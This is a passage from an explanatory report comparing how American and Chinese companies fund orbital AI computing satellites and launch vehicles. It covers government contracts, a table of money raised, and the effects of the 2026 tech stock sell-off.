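Some duplication is useful while nobody knows which design works best. Docked modules, separate satellites and different cooling systems are all worth testing, and a test satellite is cheap. Competition also helped the solar industry, but solar companies could all sell into the same growing market, while each constellation needs its own satellites, control system and customers before it is worth much.

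Rocket companies have the same problem. Curcio counts several dozen in China, and eight of them had reached orbit by early 2026. Engineers who disagree with their employer can often find a city willing to support a new company, so talent is spread across too many companies. Mergers would help, but a city that has paid for a factory has good reason to oppose a merger that would close it.

### Public money in the United States

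SpaceX has grown with the help of a great deal of public money, some of which pays for Starship, the rocket that Starmind needs. NASA has awarded the company about $4 billion to develop a version of Starship that can land astronauts on the Moon. In April 2025 the US Space Force gave SpaceX launch contracts worth an expected $5.9 billion, and Blue Origin got $2.4 billion. Blue Origin also has a $3.4 billion NASA contract for its own Moon lander.

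These contracts help pay for rockets, factories and engineers that the companies can use for computing in orbit, although none of the contracts is for that purpose. SpaceX has become less dependent on NASA. Elon Musk said in June 2025 that NASA would provide about $1.1 billion of the company's expected $15.5 billion in revenue that year.

The US government also helps American companies without spending money, most clearly through the FCC's license for a million Starmind satellites. China's computing companies have no license that large from their own regulators.

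The United States and China differ mainly in how they fund space companies. NASA and the Space Force usually pay for a result, often at a fixed price, and SpaceX keeps any profit. Chinese cities more often buy shares or support a bank loan, which gives a company money before it has achieved much. The American method suits services the government already needs, such as satellite launches, while the Chinese method can help a technology that has no customer. However, the Chinese method also makes poor projects harder to spot.

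### Money raised, earned and promised

| Company | Amount | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | $75 billion | Raised from its 2026 stock market listing |
| SpaceX | $11.4 billion | Starlink's revenue in 2025 |
| Alphabet | About $165 billion | Cash from its business in 2025 |
| Starcloud | $450 million | Raised from venture investors |
| Orbital Chenguang | $8.4 billion | Promised or possible bank credit |
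| Space String's developers | $1.5 billion | Bank credit, with a first installment of $150 million |
| Qianfan's operator | $2 billion | Raised in two share sales |
| ADA Space | $520 million | Raised in its April 2026 share sale |
| ADA Space | $100 million | Revenue in 2025 |

SpaceX's listing raised almost nine times the amount of Orbital Chenguang's credit lines and about 19 times what all Chinese commercial space companies combined received in 2025. SpaceX doesn't have to repay the money it raised.

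The table overstates how much the American companies will spend on computing in orbit. SpaceX also has to pay for Starship, Starlink and xAI. Alphabet spends most of its investment budget on data centers on the ground, and it has not published Suncatcher's share, which is probably tiny. Amazon is using its own cash to pay for Leo, an internet constellation of 3,236 satellites, and also has data centers to build.

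Small American companies have much less financial backing. Orbital, a Los Angeles startup, raised $5 million from a group led by a16z speedrun, a program for very young companies, and wants to fly its first test in 2027 (Tarre, 2026, *Orbital raises USD $5 million for AI compute satellites*). Orbital Chenguang probably has an easier path than Orbital because a city government wants it to succeed, but it is at a disadvantage against the largest American companies.

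A dollar buys more in China, which narrows the gap much more for satellites than for launches. The 40,000 yuan per kilogram that Xu quoted is about $5,800, while SpaceX charges $3,360 per kilogram for a full Falcon 9.

### When AI shares fell

American companies depend more on investors' mood, which worsened in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

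Starcloud is among the most exposed. It raised $250 million in August at a valuation of $2.3 billion, so the new investors got about 11% of the company if that valuation included their money. At half the valuation, the same amount would have bought about 22%. Starcloud was lucky to raise the money before the fall and may be able to wait for a better market, but it can't build 88,000 satellites with $450 million.

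SpaceX keeps the money it raised in its listing even if its share price falls, but that money wouldn't pay for Starmind on the scale of its license. The 100,000 satellites due by November 2035 would supply 12 gigawatts and cost $420 billion, even at Forethought's optimistic $35 billion per gigawatt. That is more than five times what the listing raised, so SpaceX would have to earn the rest, borrow it or sell more shares.

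Google and Amazon can pay for research out of their profits, though shareholders may press them to cut long-term projects first. Blue Origin depends on funding from Jeff Bezos, whose fortune is largely in Amazon shares.

One of the worries behind the fall in tech stocks could help orbital computing. Investors feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). Tighter limits on building data centers on the ground would make orbit more attractive, as long as demand for AI computing kept growing.

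Orbital Chenguang's banks don't have to reconsider their credit lines every time share prices fall, which is an advantage in a slump. But Chinese companies also need to raise money from the stock market. LandSpace, for example, has been seeking 7.5 billion yuan from a listing in Shanghai. Local governments also have less to spend, because their income from land sales fell by more than 40% between 2021 and 2024. Beijing is richer than most cities and could probably keep paying for test satellites through a long downturn. A gigawatt data centre in orbit would cost far more than a city could fund as research, and by that stage the banks would want to see customers.
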